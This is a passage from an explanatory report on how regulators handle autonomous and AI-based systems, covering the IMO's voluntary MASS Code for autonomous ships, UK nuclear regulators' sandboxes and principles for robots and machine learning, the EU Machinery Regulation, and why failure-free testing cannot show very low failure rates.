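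The FDA also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. This would get useful products to patients sooner, but it depends on monitoring that catches errors, and the present reporting system seems to catch few. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments, with widely varying advice.

### Britain's approach and the AI Airlock

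The MHRA also uses intended purpose to decide whether a product is a medical device. In 2023 it said that a general-purpose language model is unlikely to be a device if its developer makes no medical claims for it, but that a model developed or adapted for a medical purpose probably is. By that test, an agent sold to adjust patients' medication would be a device, but an office assistant that a doctor asks about a dose would not. The test is easy to apply, but it depends more on the developer's claims than on how people use the product.

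The MHRA uses a regulatory sandbox, the AI Airlock, to find out what evidence such products need. Each company works with the regulator and other experts on a specific problem, but taking part does not mean its product is approved. The MHRA chose five technologies for the pilot in December 2024. Philips studied how to test software that drafts the summary at the end of a radiology report. AutoMedica examined whether a language model produces less made-up information when its answers must come from approved clinical guidelines.

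The sandbox's second phase began in 2025 with seven technologies, including AI that takes notes during consultations. A summary that leaves out an allergy could lead a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. The sandbox lets the MHRA study such errors before it writes detailed rules, though the few companies that volunteer may not represent those that most need supervision. In October 2026, MHRA and FDA officials were still discussing how to develop frameworks better suited to generative AI, as RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reported.

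## What does the international code for autonomous ships require?

A cargo ship may visit a dozen countries in a few months, so most of its safety rules are international. Those rules assume a crew is on board. The main treaty, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), relies on the crew to keep a lookout, fight fires and deal with breakdowns. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), three committees of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) began reviewing their rules for autonomous ships in 2018. In May 2026 the IMO adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code).

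### A voluntary code for cargo ships

The Code is voluntary, and its provisions use "should" where a binding code would use "shall". The IMO invited governments to apply it from 1 July 2026. It covers cargo ships that fall under SOLAS, but not high-speed cargo craft, passenger ships or warships. The IMO also invited governments to apply it, as far as practicable, to autonomous ships below 500 gross tonnage.

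A ship's flag state, the country where it is registered, applies the Code if it considers the other rules impracticable or insufficient for a ship with autonomous or remotely operated functions. The ship may still have a full crew, because the Code covers single functions as well as whole ships. A function is autonomous if the equipment can determine what to do, under specified conditions, without human intervention. This definition covers both programmed and trained software. The technology must also augment or replace work that the crew would otherwise do, so more automation alone does not bring a ship under the Code. This requirement is hard to apply because an ordinary autopilot already does the work of a helmsman.

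The IMO plans to adopt a binding version of the Code in 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036, according to the IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. Before then, governments and companies are to report how the voluntary Code works in practice during an "experience-building phase". The working group ran out of time to draft a framework for this phase, so there is no agreement yet on what to report or in what form. The committee plans to take this up at its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December, according to the IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026).

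A certificate under the Code does not determine where a ship may go. The NUS Centre for International Law's *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* notes that a technical committee negotiated the Code, but that it must also be consistent with the law of the sea. During the committee's debate, one state reiterated its right to regulate the entry of autonomous ships into its waters.

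### As safe as a conventional ship

The Code uses the level of safety expected of a conventional ship as its benchmark. Unlike SORA, the method for drones, it gives no target accident rate. The applicant and the flag state agree on evaluation criteria for each ship, so two flag states could accept different evidence for the same design. This matters to owners because a certificate lapses when a ship changes flag, and the new flag state must be fully satisfied before it issues another.

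Accident records are unlikely to show whether a ship meets the benchmark. Suppose a type of conventional ship has a serious collision once every 200 years of operation. Owners of autonomous ships would need about 600 ship-years without a serious collision to show, with 95% confidence, that their ships are no worse. A fleet of 20 would take 30 years to accumulate that record. The flag state therefore has to rely mainly on a risk assessment and tests.

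The committee's report describes Parts I and II of the Code as prescriptive and Part III as goal-based. Some of the prescriptive provisions are very broad, such as the provision that systems should be robust. Part III breaks each goal into functional requirements and, for many of them, expected performances. Under the goal of safe navigation, for example, one functional requirement is that the system can act under the international collision regulations, and one expected performance is that its changes of course and speed are timely. The Code doesn't define "timely", so the applicant and the flag state have to work out how many minutes or miles that means for a particular ship.

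### The ship's envelope and each system's domain

Approval starts from the ship's concept of operations, including which functions are autonomous or remotely controlled and who supervises them. A ship may use several modes of operation in one voyage. For example, its crew might steer it out of port and then hand control to software in open water.

The Code sets operating limits for the whole ship and for each autonomous or remotely operated system on it. The ship's operational envelope describes its capabilities and limits, including its route, the weather, the traffic and the connection to shore. Each system has its own operational design domain (ODD), so a system can leave its ODD while the ship stays within its envelope.

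| Condition | What has happened | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | Every system is within its ODD | The voyage continues |
| Degraded state | A system has left its ODD, but the ship is still within its envelope | The voyage continues within the limits set for that situation |
| Fallback state | The ship can't stay within its envelope | The ship enters a predefined condition that avoids harm until it can return to normal |
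| Beyond the fallback states | The predefined fallback states no longer cover the situation | The owner's contingency plan takes effect |

The IMO does not use the terms "fallback state" and "degraded state" consistently. The chapter on system design describes continued operation at reduced performance as a fallback state, although the definitions would usually make that a degraded state. A binding version should correct this, because entering a fallback state triggers alerts and predefined procedures.

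Under the Code, each system should also detect whether it is within its ODD. This is feasible for fog, which a sensor can measure. But this check doesn't help when a trained camera system misses an unusual boat on a clear day, because every listed condition is still within limits and the ship continues as normal.

### Fog, followed by a lost connection

Suppose a small container ship sails along a coast with nobody on board. Its master works in a remote operations centre, and software steers the ship using cameras and radar. The camera system's ODD requires visibility of at least 2 nautical miles. The ship's envelope allows it to sail in visibility down to half a nautical mile if the radar works, the ship slows to 7 knots and the centre has a live connection. These figures are illustrative.

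Fog cuts visibility to 1 mile. This puts the camera system outside its ODD, so the ship alerts the centre and slows from 14 knots to 7. It is in a degraded state but still within its envelope. If another ship approaches head-on at 14 knots, the two will meet less than three minutes after it becomes visible. A radar that detects it at 10 miles gives nearly half an hour's warning. But the radar may detect a small wooden fishing boat much later, so the flag state should ask whether the envelope relies too heavily on radar.

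Then the ship loses its connection to shore. Under the Code, connectivity should survive any single failure, so in this example both the satellite and mobile links have failed. Because its envelope requires a connection, the ship enters a fallback state. Its predefined response is to leave the shipping lane and anchor, which should be possible without a crew under the Code. In deep water, it would need another response, such as holding its position. Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at any time.

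The result depends heavily on how the owner wrote the envelope. If the envelope had allowed the ship to sail for an hour without a connection, the same failure would have caused only a degraded state. The flag state therefore has to check that the owner hasn't avoided fallback states by making the envelope too broad.

The lost connection also makes two of the Code's provisions hard to meet. The ship should notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but without a link it can't, so they would have to infer the problem from the loss of signal. The master should have the means to intervene, but the software is in sole control until the link returns. The Code deals with this by requiring owners to assess the risk of each fallback state, be able to test the response in advance, and show that being in that state creates no intolerable risk.

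If the anchor drags, the ship is no longer in its fallback state and the centre activates a contingency plan, such as calling a tug. Under the Code, emergency towing gear should work remotely or automatically if there is no other quick way to deploy it.

The fog and the lost connection were separate events in this example, but one electrical fault could disable both the cameras and the link. The Code requires applicants to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once. As with a train's two obstacle detectors, backups provide much less protection if they tend to fail together.

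### Five steps to approval

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1. Preliminary design development | The applicant submits the concept of operations, an outline design and a high-level risk assessment |
| 2. Preliminary design approval | The applicant submits a full risk assessment, a division of tasks between people and machines, a list of departures from existing rules, and a test plan |
| 3. Testing and simulation | The applicant carries out the plan and reports the results |
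| 4. Final approval | The applicant shows that the evidence meets the agreed requirements, and the ship has its initial survey |
| 5. Operation | The owner keeps to the conditions of approval, and surveyors inspect the ship regularly |

The steps may overlap, and the applicant may have to revise earlier documents as the design changes. The test plan should cover unexpected inputs, system failures and fallback states. The IMO recommends model tests or simulations before the full-scale test, but does not accept simulation as a substitute. Testers would therefore have to cut the container ship's real connection at sea and see whether the ship anchors.

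A ship needs permission to sail before it can lawfully gather this kind of evidence. The flag state can issue a provisional certificate, which lets the ship start operating during step 3. The applicant must first test the individual systems and have any simulation results accepted. The certificate is limited to a stated period and area, and the ship should have extra protection during the trials, such as a crew on board who can take over. A remote operations centre can also get a provisional certificate.

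Before the IMO adopted the Code, its committee heard that it was still unclear whether the flag state or the coastal state should issue provisional certificates. The final text assigns this to the "Administration", which in SOLAS means the flag state. Coastal states may still want a say, since trials could take place in their waters.

### What happens when the ship or its software changes

If a change to the ship's systems or to the original assumptions alters the concept of operations, the owner should repeat the affected part of the risk assessment. The IMO gives the example of adding a second ship to a remote operations centre that is approved to control one. The operators would have less attention to give the first ship, even though nothing on it has changed.

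The code is less clear about software updates. The owner should re-evaluate the concept of operations after a software change. Surveyors should inspect the ship again after major modifications, which may include updates that affect the compatibility, security or stability of a software system. But a retrained camera system could be compatible, secure and stable and still be worse at spotting fishing boats. If it does the same job under the same conditions, the concept of operations may not change either. An owner could reasonably conclude that the update needs no new risk assessment, while a cautious flag state could treat it as a major modification.

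The Code also has no equivalent of the FDA's change control plan. A flag state could make a similar plan a condition of approval, but the Code doesn't require it to.

### A human master and a certified control centre

Every ship under the Code should have a human master who is responsible for it at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master can work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anybody else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at any moment and each has enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

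The navigation software may draw up a voyage plan, but the master has to approve it. People should be able to override the software immediately, using simple controls that are independent of it. The Code expects operators to be ready at all times to take over autonomous functions, but it is uncertain whether remote supervisors can do so in time.

Some of the master's duties are difficult to carry out from shore. A ship with no crew to pull people out of the water must still meet any legal duty to help those in distress. The Code therefore calls for rescue equipment that people can use without a crew, a safe place for them to stay, and a way for them to talk to the centre.

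A remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates. Its operators should have at least the qualifications that the international convention on seafarers' training requires, plus training in remote operation. The Code sets no maximum number of ships per operator. It leaves staffing to the flag state, which has to consider workload in emergencies as well as in normal operation.

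The Code allows a flag state to treat the centre as directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that existing rules on keeping watch may apply there. One delegation objected that there was too little experience with such centres to decide this, and wanted to wait for evidence from the experience-building phase. The objection seems fair, because an officer on a bridge can feel the ship roll and hear another ship's horn, while a remote operator perceives only what the sensors and connection provide.

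### Software that engineers write and software that they train

Chapter 10 of the Code sets out principles for software under eight headings: proportionality, reliability, safety and security, transparency and explainability, accountability, robustness, controllability and unintended bias. It does not distinguish between programmed and trained software and has no provisions on training data, labels or independent test sets. Its closest reference is to "auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure". The standards it cites, such as IEC 61508, deal with conventional software, quality management or cybersecurity.

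The IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) nevertheless says the Code supports the safe integration of "AI-enabled" ships. The difference may be because the IMO set out to write a technology-neutral code. The container ship's owner and every flag state that receives an application must therefore each decide what evidence a trained camera system needs.

Some of the Code's principles are hard to apply to neural networks. Software should be "transparent and explainable" for all its decisions, which could exclude most trained systems if read literally. The Code qualifies this based on whether the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology. Its provision on bias is a single sentence with no examples, but it might apply to a camera system that recognises container ships better than wooden fishing boats because its training images came from large commercial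 ports.

Part III adds little on trained software. Its chapter on remote operations refers back to chapter 10. Its chapter on navigation calls for the system to monitor its surroundings continuously and predict what will happen next, but sets no limit on how many vessels the system may miss.

The navigation chapter is also less demanding about independent checks than the chapters on fire and stability. The means of detecting a fire should be independent of the means of confirming it. An independent function or a human operator should be able to supervise the stability control system continuously and detect poor performance. For navigation, the ship needs an independent override and another way to operate safely if the system fails. An override helps only if somebody knows that the software has missed a boat, and a camera system may miss one without showing any sign of failure.

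Records could help investigators find such errors after an accident. Ships should log enough to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions, and keep the data for at least 30 days. Authorities can ask for the data, and every ship under the Code should meet the SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders. Thirty days may be enough for an obvious collision, but it is short for finding a pattern of near misses. Annual surveys may include inspecting operational records, but an owner who keeps only the minimum could show the surveyor just the last month. To replay a trained system's mistake, investigators would also need the original sensor data and the exact software version, neither of which the Code specifically mentions.

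### Where owners can find more detail

A footnote in the Code refers to several risk assessment methods, including the European Maritime Safety Agency's Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). Analysts using RBAT divide the ship's functions into control actions, such as detecting a vessel or changing course, and consider how each could go wrong. They then weigh the severity of the worst outcome against the effectiveness of the remaining layers of protection. This way, they don't have to estimate how often software will fail, which is especially hard for a trained system.

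Suppose the container ship's camera system misses a fishing boat in clear weather. The worst outcome is that people drown. The analysts might count the radar and the remote operator as two layers of protection, but if the operator watches the sea through the same cameras, the second layer is only partly independent. RBAT can reveal this weakness in the design but not how often the camera system misses boats, so the owner needs separate tests for that.

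The international Code is voluntary, but Britain has binding rules for some smaller craft. The third edition of its Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, has an annex on remotely operated unmanned vessels less than 24 metres long, such as survey boats. Because the annex is about remote control, it is less useful for judging software that makes its own decisions.

Classification societies supply much of the technical detail for larger ships, and a flag state may authorise them to issue full certificates under the Code. Chapter 10 cites UR E22, a requirement on computer-based systems from the International Association of Classification Societies. UR E22 sorts systems into three categories, according to whether a failure would cause no danger, could eventually cause danger or could cause it immediately. The categories work like integrity levels, with suppliers having to provide more evidence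 for the more dangerous ones. UR E22 also requires suppliers to manage software changes, but it does not provide a method for showing that a neural network has learned the right thing.

Individual societies also have their own rules. DNV, based in Norway, has class notations (labels showing that a ship meets particular rules) for autonomous and remotely operated functions. The notations distinguish remote control, decision support, supervised autonomy and full autonomy, so an owner can see which requirements apply to each. The American society ABS also publishes requirements for such functions.

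Kei, an ABS vice-president, writes in *MASS Momentum* (2026) that the industry has shifted its focus from fully unmanned ships to supervised and remotely supported ones. A project that ABS joined in June 2026 fits this description. It plans a very large ore carrier whose bridge would be empty only under defined low-risk conditions, such as on the open ocean (MarineLink, *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge*, 2026). In the Code's terms, the empty bridge would be one mode of operation within the ship's envelope.

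ABS is developing the concept with the shipowner, the shipbuilder and the navigation software company, and is also evaluating its safety. Early involvement lets ABS find hazards while the design is still cheap to change. But if a flag state later relies on ABS to assess the finished ship, the flag state should make sure that people who did not work on the concept review the safety evidence.

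## How do nuclear and workplace safety regulators treat robots in hazardous places?

The shipping code compares an autonomous ship with a conventional one. On a nuclear site, the obvious comparison is between a robot and the worker it would replace, who receives a dose of radiation on every job. Because it spares the worker that dose, a robot may be worth using even if it sometimes makes mistakes that a person would not.

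British law limits the radiation dose a worker may receive. Even below that limit, a company must reduce risks until they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means adopting a safety measure unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) explains that companies normally show risks are ALARP by following established good practice, and use cost-benefit analysis only where good practice doesn't fit.

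The company licensed to run a nuclear site writes the safety case. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges it against its Safety Assessment Principles, which are mostly goal-based. For example, the licensee must show that it understands and controls the hazards on its site.

### Weighing the risk a robot adds against the dose it saves

As an illustration, suppose two workers survey a nuclear waste pond 20 times a year and each receives 0.2 millisieverts (mSv) per visit. Their combined dose is 8 mSv a year. A robot could do the surveys instead, but once every ten years it might hit something, and three people would receive 2 mSv each while dealing with the damage. Their combined dose would average 0.6 mSv a year.

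The robot cuts the total radiation dose by more than 90%, but the company may still not have met its duty. If a cheap bumper would prevent most collisions, the company has to fit one. It also has to count the dose to anyone who retrieves the robot if it breaks down in the pond.

ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) advises companies to compare an AI system with the alternatives over its whole life. Anderson and Dennis would even let a company argue that a prototype's long-term benefits outweigh its immediate disadvantages. This could help a useful technology get started, but a promised future benefit is much harder for a regulator to check than a dose reading.

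### The 2021 white paper

*Regulating Safety and Security in Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2020) reported that ONR had no guidance specific to autonomous systems. Two workshops on nuclear robots had also found no standard good practice for building them so that they can be robustly verified. The researchers therefore worked with ONR on principles, which Luckcuck, Fisher and colleagues (2021) published as *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use*. The table applies some of them to a hypothetical pond robot.

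| Stage | Recommendation | Pond robot |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Define each task and how it could fail; keep physical barriers and remote control as backups | An operator can steer the robot home if its software fails |
| Verification | Combine mathematical proof, simulation and physical tests, with the strongest methods for the parts that matter most to safety | Engineers prove the collision rules, simulate a survey, then test in a clean pond |
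| Operation | Check the robot's behaviour against its requirements as it works, and enforce limits where necessary | A monitor slows the robot near the walls |
| Recovery | Show that people can safely reach or remove the robot even if all of it fails | Staff can pull it out by a tether |

The principles also discourage letting systems learn while in service unless it is absolutely necessary, and using opaque machine learning where a method that is easier to analyse would do. Companies should introduce autonomy in stages, perhaps starting with software that only advises the operator.

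Luckcuck and colleagues want decision-making software kept separate from components that are hard to analyse. A trained image classifier, for example, should control the motors only through a simpler "governor" that engineers can check.

Engineers can write the governor's decisions as explicit rules and verify them formally, by proving mathematically that a property always holds. One method, model checking, explores every state the program can reach. Physical tests cover only a sample of situations, and with a robot they are slow and sometimes dangerous. The rule "if a wall is closer than one metre, do not move towards it" is precise enough for engineers to prove that the governor obeys it, even though a pond wall is no easier to specify completely than a pedestrian.

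However, the proof is only as useful as the information the governor receives. If the classifier mistakes a wall for open water, the governor can follow its rules perfectly and still let the robot hit the wall, so simulation and testing are still necessary. The white paper cites a study in which engineers found 33 bugs during a robot's field test and could reproduce all but one in a fairly crude simulation. This is encouraging, but reproducing a known bug is easier than finding a new one.

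One of the principles seems too strict because it would keep people away from a robot until the developer had shown that the robot could not harm them under any circumstances, including failures. A developer may be able to show this for a small, slow machine but is unlikely to manage it for a heavy one. The ALARP duty also does not require zero risk.

### A bumper or a verified agent

Anderson and Dennis wrote a safety case for a hypothetical robot boat that surveys a waste pond. ONR and the site operator, Sellafield, commented on it. The safety case assumed that the main hazard to address was a collision that would give a dose below 2 mSv, and it offered two ways to deal with it.

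The simple way is to surround the robot with whiskers that trip a switch when they touch something, cutting power to the propellers. The company can make a strong reliability claim for this device because so little can go wrong with it. But the device can only stop the robot, even where steering away would be better.

The more capable design has a rule-based program that can steer around obstacles detected by either the image classifier or a separate collision sensor. The safety claim depends on the sensor and the rules, because Anderson and Dennis thought it infeasible to make a claim for the classifier. A timer could stop the robot if the program took too long to react.

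They were reasonably certain that a company could already use the whiskers. The steering program would have to wait, because the tools for verifying such programs were academic software, not yet mature enough for a nuclear site. An autonomous robot could therefore be acceptable in 2023, as long as nobody relied on its autonomy for safety.

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) describes a working prototype of a verified safety program for a four-wheeled robot that inspects a simulated nuclear waste store. Ordinary navigation software drives the robot, and a separate "agent", a small program that reasons from explicit rules, can stop it. The agent's one safety requirement is that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 centimetres.

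The researchers turned that sentence into a logical formula and used a model checker to confirm that the agent satisfies it in every possible execution. They used a second tool to verify the connection between the agent and the navigation software, then tested the whole system in simulation and in the laboratory.

The proof covers the agent's decision to stop, but not whether the wheels stop in time. A robot that reacts instantly and brakes at 1 metre per second squared can stop within 5 centimetres only from speeds below about 0.3 metres per second (√(2 × 1 × 0.05)). The proof also doesn't cover the sensor processing or the software that carries messages between programs. In the simulated version, the agent and the navigation software use the same laser scans, so one faulty sensor could give both wrong data. A real safety case would need a separate sensor, as in the design for the pond robot,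 or strong evidence that the shared one is reliable.

### Do ONR's principles fit machine learning?

The verified agent contains no machine learning, so it fits more easily into ONR's existing approach. ONR commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to find out whether the regulator's principles would also work for learned components. The resulting desk review, ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), compared the principles and their guidance with the properties of machine learning. It concluded that the principles were sound but the guidance needed more interpretation.

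One difficulty was that a licensee must understand its safety systems, but full understanding is not feasible for most commercial AI products. Adelard suggested asking instead for a "reasonable understanding" that depends on how autonomous the system is and how important it is to safety. It pointed out that the people responsible for a safety case already rely on complex mathematical models of how metal cracks without understanding them in detail.

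For safety software, ONR expects two "legs" of evidence: excellent development, and independent checks of the finished product. The first leg includes testing every function of the system, a requirement that is hard to interpret for a neural network that works on millions of possible images. Adelard also found that ONR had not explained what each kind of evidence contributes to safety, which makes it difficult to judge whether a new technique for neural networks is a fair substitute for the existing evidence.

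One of ONR's existing principles is that safety systems should avoid complexity, so an applicant would have to show why a simpler system without AI could not do the job. Another restricts changes to a safety system's configuration, which would be a serious obstacle to continual learning.

The principle that safety should depend as little as possible on human action makes sense when the alternative is a simple automatic valve, but it could lead a company to use a neural network that is less reliable than the human operator. Adelard suggested clarifying the principle.

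### The 2023 sandbox

ONR next discussed specific applications with the Environment Agency, nuclear companies and researchers in a regulatory sandbox, described in ONR and the Environment Agency's *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*. Participants worked through mock safety cases, without operating an AI system, to see what evidence a company would need and whether it could get it.

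In one case, AI would help to find structural defects in a nuclear plant. Human inspectors found about 90% of defects, and the AI might reduce their exposure to radiation by recommending which parts to inspect. Participants thought it should first be used in an advisory role, on parts that don't matter to safety. They saw much less scope for using machine learning as the main argument that the most critical structures are safe.

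The other case was a robot handling highly radioactive material inside a glovebox, a sealed container that technicians normally reach into through built-in gloves. The main danger was that the robot's arm would break the container. Participants decided the key change was to make the container strong enough to withstand the greatest force the arm could exert in any foreseeable fault. If the container holds, a bad decision by the AI may ruin the work but won't release the material.

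The group did not think the reliability of an AI component could be quantified, and advised companies to assume that the component will fail, with a probability of 1, where failure could have serious consequences. For example, if a separate guard fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, the company can claim only the guard's protection, however good the AI seems.

The AI still has to work reasonably well. Anderson and Dennis warn that a guard that operates too often may wear out, or annoy operators so much that they disable it. A company therefore needs some evidence of how well the AI works, even when the company claims no safety benefit from it.

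Sandbox participants also recommended locking the algorithms and controlling any modification. They thought a system that keeps learning might help with tasks unrelated to safety, but that its use for safe operation was unlikely to be justifiable. If the AI fails, the system should enter a safe state automatically and give the operator enough time to decide what to do.

### Weld radiographs and nuclear waste

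A second sandbox ran from September 2025 to March 2026, and ONR's report on it is dated April 2026. The sandbox examined more detailed proposals from four companies, all using frozen models trained on labelled images. As in 2023, participants discussed mock safety cases, and ONR stressed that the findings were not a formal regulatory position.

Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station want to use AI to check radiographs of welds, because a defective weld could leak radioactive material. One model would detect defects and another would classify each defect as acceptable or unacceptable. A radiographer would review every image flagged for an unacceptable defect but only a sample of the rest.

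The target is the current industry standard of detecting 90% of unacceptable defects with 95% confidence. A company could meet it by finding 29 out of 29 independent defects, because a model that detected only 90% would do that less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). A model that meets the target could still miss one defect in ten, and the radiographer might never see it. The developers had also trained and tested the models only on images with defects, so the tests couldn't show how often the AI would raise a false alarm about a sound weld.

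Sellafield and Nuclear Restoration Services proposed two uses in waste management. In one, AI would watch drops of radioactive sludge fall, estimate how runny the sludge is, and advise an operator how far to fill a container. The preliminary target is to be right about at least two drops in every set of three. A model that was right about 80% of drops would miss this target in about one set in ten, if its errors were independent. The operator makes the final decision, so safety depends partly on the operator noticing a bad estimate.

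In the other, an AI would use a camera to pick out particular items of waste, and a conventional gamma detector would check their radioactivity. The AI detected about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process had put no waste in the wrong category. As ONR describes it, the detector checks the items the AI has identified, so it would also need to check the remaining waste, or something else would have to catch the items the AI missed.

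ONR found no fundamental reason why these proposals would be incompatible with existing regulation, but it says that whether they are safe enough will depend on the detailed design. A separate team at ONR will assess any real application, which is reassuring because the project also aimed to accelerate the use of AI.

ONR also says the project confirmed that Britain's goal-based rules have an advantage over more prescriptive ones. The evidence for this is weak, because the participants never tried the same proposals under prescriptive rules and discussed only two kinds of application.

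### The route map and the joint nuclear principles

Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems*, completed for ONR in March 2026, suggests which systems to allow first. It rates the relative risk of deployment as low if a system only informs or advises, medium if it has limited control, and high if it is fully autonomous. It also rates the consequences of failure.

| | No impact on safety functions | Minor impact | Significant impact |
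|---|---|---|---|
| Failures are detectable | Low | Low | Medium |
| Failures are undetectable | Low | Medium | High |

An undetectable failure includes an answer that is plausible but wrong. The weld reader shows why the two ratings can differ. It controls no machinery, but a missed defect looks exactly like a correct "cleared" result, and if the weld matters to nuclear safety, the consequences could put the reader in the high category. Adelard similarly warns that even advice can be dangerous if it misleads operators about a critical decision. The second table leaves out how often a system fails because Adelard thinks this may be hard to determine for machine learning.

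The route map would start with systems that can't affect safety functions, such as software that predicts when parts need maintenance. Next would come systems that conventional guards can keep within limits, then systems that are harder to monitor but have tolerable consequences or a safe state. AI in safety-critical roles would come last, under tight restrictions. Adelard judged that the industry was still early in the first of three research phases, which it expected to take one to two years. It expected more complex systems to take three to ten years.

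The ratings build on principles that ONR published with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission in September 2024. These cover the use of existing engineering principles, human and organisational factors, system architecture, management throughout the system's life, and documentation of the safety argument. The three regulators also classified AI by how autonomous it is and how significant a failure would be. A company that operates in all three countries can use the principles to plan its evidence, but they are high-level, and the company still needs approval from each country.

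### Factories, warehouses and mines

Outside nuclear sites, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces the same general duty to reduce risk. It expects employers to assess the risks of any AI that affects health and safety. However, HSE seldom approves machines in advance, so an inspector may not read the risk assessment until after an accident. HSE took part in ONR's work on weld radiographs, so it may be able to use some of that evidence in other industries.

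Western Australia's mine safety regulator published a code of practice for mobile autonomous mining in 2015. The code covers the whole operation, including the area where driverless vehicles work and the people who enter it. A mine can keep the public out, much as a metro can, but crews still have to go in to repair roads and machines. Controlling who enters the area, and when, can therefore matter as much as a vehicle's ability to detect obstacles.

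The EU regulates machines before their makers sell them. Its Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, is due to replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation will apply directly in every member state, though dealers can still sell machines that makers placed on the market under the old directive.

The regulation has specific provisions for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The maker's risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the behaviour evolves in the way the maker intended. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time. Where software performs a safety function, the machine must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year, compared with 30 days in the shipping code.

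If a self-evolving system based on machine learning performs a safety function, a notified body has to assess it, and the maker's own declaration that it complies is not enough. A robot arm could need this assessment if its camera system uses machine learning to stop it when a person approaches, while one that uses machine learning only to choose which box to pick up might not.

The wording fits frozen models poorly because they are not self-evolving in the ordinary sense. If the provisions covered only systems that learn in service, a maker could avoid the outside assessment by freezing the model, even though it might still fail to recognise a person kneeling beside the machine.

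## What do regulators rely on when testing cannot prove a system safe?

A notified body assessing a robot's trained camera system can ask the maker for more tests, as can most of the other regulators. But many safety rules require failure rates so low that nobody can run enough tests to show that a system meets them.

### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a drone has a small probability p of failing in any hour, independent of the other hours. The chance that it flies n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). If it does fly n hours without a failure, the tester can rule out, with 95% confidence, any value of p that gives this result a chance below 5%. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, this puts the failure rate below about 3/n per hour at that confidence level, a bound statisticians call the rule of three.

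| Claim | Failure-free hours needed | One machine running nonstop | 1,000 drones flying 8 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than one failure per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| Less than one per million hours | 3 million | 342 years | 375 days |
| Less than one per billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years | About 1,000 years |

A single failure raises the middle requirement to about 4.7 million hours.

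Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, gave the classic statement of the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They calculated that, for a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear even with 10,000 copies on test. Extrapolating from data on six programs, they estimated that even if testers fixed bugs along the way, finding the last one that mattered would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the same argument about self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without one to show that it was no worse.

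Drone regulators use the rule of three for less demanding claims. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) lets a designer support some safety objectives with 30 failure-free hours at SAIL I, 300 at SAIL II and 3,000 at SAIL III. These figures are far below 3 million because the tests cover only loss of control and SORA assumes, without evidence from the flights, that few such losses kill anyone.

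EASA does not consider the functional test-based method feasible from SAIL IV upwards. Britain is more permissive. The UK CAA's *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology* specifies 30,000 hours at SAIL IV, which would take ten drones just over a year at 8 hours a day. The CAA also warns that hours of operation may not be an accurate way to assess software. A motor wears out with use, but a software fault can stay hidden until a particular input triggers it, and 3,000 hours on similar routes may never include that input.

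Records from ordinary operations can be larger but harder to interpret. DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025) reports one flyaway in 1,411,183 flight hours among operators surveyed by an industry group, which argued that SORA overstates the risk. The article gives the rate as one in 714,000 hours, but its own counts work out to one in 1.4 million. Even if every operator reported accurately, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate would be about one flyaway per 300,000 hours. The total also combines operators whose drones and flying conditions may differ, so it is weak evidence about any particular drone over a city.

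### What an update or a new place does to the record

The rule of three assumes that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. EASA's *Means of Compliance to Special Condition Light UAS* (2022) therefore requires designers to freeze the drone's configuration before test flights begin. If they change the design during testing, they may have to run extra tests to show that the earlier hours still count, or in extreme cases start the test flights again.

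A fleet of 1,000 drones flying 8 hours a day collects 240,000 hours in a 30-day month. If the company updates the software every month and cannot carry evidence over from earlier versions, it can never show a failure rate below about one in 80,000 hours for the version in use. The company also has an incentive to leave known faults unrepaired, because it could lose the record it has built up by fixing them.

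Moving a system to a new place can matter just as much. Suppose a drone fails once in 10 million hours in dry weather and once in 100,000 hours in heavy rain. It would fail about once in 5 million hours in a town where it rains heavily 1% of the time, but about once in 480,000 hours in a town where it rains heavily 20% of the time. It would meet a target of one failure per million hours only in the first town.

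### Narrower operating limits

A regulator could forbid flights in heavy rain. The test hours would then resemble the later flights more closely, which would make the record more trustworthy. Showing a rate of one failure per million hours would still take 3 million hours, even on a single dry route. If the drone is kept away from people, the regulator can tolerate more frequent failures and accept a shorter test.

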